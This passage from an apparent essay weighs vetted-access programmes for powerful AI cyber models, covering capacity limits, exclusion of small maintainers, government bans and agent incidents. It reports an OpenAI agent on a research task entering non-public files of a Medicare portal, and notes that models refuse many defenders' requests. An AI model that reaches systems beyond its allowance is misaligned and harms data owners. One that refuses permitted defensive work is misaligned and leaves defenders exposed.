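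This arrangement depends on the specialists and the local expert sharing information. The billing clerk may not think to mention an unwritten refund rule, and the specialists may not know to ask about it. The local expert should therefore describe the task at the start, test the finished work, and be able to reject it.

Rules against misuse can get in the way of this cooperation. Anthropic allows approved security firms to use Claude on a customer's behalf as a managed service. The customer never gives the model instructions or sees its raw output, and receives only work that the firm's staff have reviewed. This stops an unvetted customer from directing the model toward an attack, but it also keeps the people who know the customer's system best away from the agent while it works. They can still explain the system to the firm's staff and examine the final report, but they can't correct a misunderstanding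 as it arises.

OpenAI's standard terms don't allow approved organisations to use Daybreak for customers, though OpenAI has a separate programme for partners. A company without its own security staff would have to find one of these partners or go without Daybreak.

### Limited capacity and lost access

Every central team has limited capacity. If it can handle 1,000 deployments a year and receives 1,200 requests, it ends the year with a backlog of 200, and a new request then waits about ten weeks. Some people will use an agent without permission instead of waiting. The team may also review less carefully because of approval fatigue.

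The vetted programmes already show some signs of strain. Anthropic says high demand is delaying its decisions on Red Team Access. Every administrator counts toward the limit of 75 or 25 users, and if an organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the bottleneck in cybersecurity is now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws. Giving a small group of specialists a better model for finding flaws may therefore mostly add to the backlog.

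Counting only the errors a restriction prevents leaves out the harm that delay can cause. If a restriction keeps a defender from analysing an attack for a week, the attacker has another week inside the system. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that leading AI models had been refusing many defenders' requests as companies tried to keep the same abilities from attackers.

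Restricting access may hurt smaller organisations most. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that vetted access protects companies that can afford compliance contracts, but not the volunteers and small projects whose open-source software those companies rely on. A flaw in a small project can affect thousands of products, so excluding its maintainer could put everyone who uses those products at risk.

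The current terms address part of this objection. Individual open-source maintainers with an ordinary paid subscription can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access, which includes Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announced a small number of pilot grants for open-source security. OpenAI says a commercial agreement alone does not guarantee access, and individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue. But its newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards under Blue. A lone maintainer who needs these models with fewer refusals would normally have to belong to an organisation with Red.

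Neither company lets individuals apply for its higher tiers. A small testing firm without industry accreditation or similar proof can apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access only if it has been registered for at least a year, employs at least two certified testers and provides evidence of recent work. These conditions make it harder to obtain the model through a fake firm, but they would also exclude a skilled tester who has just started a business.

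O'Shei also points out that a restriction only helps until equivalent models are widely available. Anthropic made the same prediction when it launched Project Glasswing. This weakens restrictions meant to prevent misuse, because an attacker can switch to whichever powerful model is easiest to get. Restrictions meant to prevent mistakes last longer. For example, a hospital can still decide who uses its own diagnostic system after another company has released a better one to the public.

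### Who chooses the specialists?

Anthropic and OpenAI decide for themselves who may use their restricted models. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Companies have good reasons to keep this power, since they know their models well and may have to act quickly against an attacker. But they are also choosing among their own customers. Under the published terms, rejected applicants can't appeal to an independent body, though Anthropic lets them reapply after seven days.

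Governments have a growing role in deciding who can use risky models. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in collaboration with the US government. In June 2026, the White House directed that no foreign national, inside or outside the United States, should use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic responded by pausing both models for all users, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations with the government's approval.

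A ban based on nationality may serve national security, but it does not select operators by competence, since it would have excluded an expert engineer who was German while admitting an American beginner. The pause also cut off defenders whom Anthropic had already vetted, so an organisation that relies on a restricted model needs a plan for losing it at short notice.

Anthropic has suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually be the best place for large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also set the criteria for access and hear appeals. Like the companies now, it would find those criteria hard to set, because nobody has shown which qualifications predict that a person will operate an agent safely.

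Knowledge of the task is a better basis for choosing specialists within a company than seniority or enthusiasm for AI, though managers may be tempted to rely on those. But the KPMG study suggests that knowing the task doesn't guarantee good supervision. Managers could therefore also give candidates work with planted errors and see who catches them without spoiling the correct parts.

### Serious incidents at an expert organisation

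Few organisations know more about AI agents than OpenAI, but its agents have still caused serious incidents. In June 2026, one of them got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. It was carrying out a health research task at the time, according to *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026). Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June.

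These incidents show that expertise in building AI doesn't prevent serious errors. They are weaker evidence about the effect of operators' expertise, because nobody gave the same tasks to less expert people. Beginners might have caused more incidents, or fewer if they had used less capable agents on less ambitious tasks. Technical limits on which systems an agent can reach would have protected the portal whoever was in charge.

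The Medicare case also raises the question of who finds out when a specialist team makes a mistake. The public learned of the June breach only in late September. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) describes officials' anger that OpenAI had taken months to disclose it. The government may have caused some of the delay, since *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that emails and texts revealed delays in Canberra too. An organisation that reserves risky work for a small team should therefore require the team to report incidents to somebody outside it by a deadline.

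OpenAI's 19 cases don't give an incident rate because the number of deployments is missing. The rate would be 0.19% if there were 10,000 deployments, and a thousand times lower if there were 10 million. The count also depends on how hard a company looks for misconduct and how much of it the company publishes, so a company that reports 19 incidents may be safer than one that reports none.
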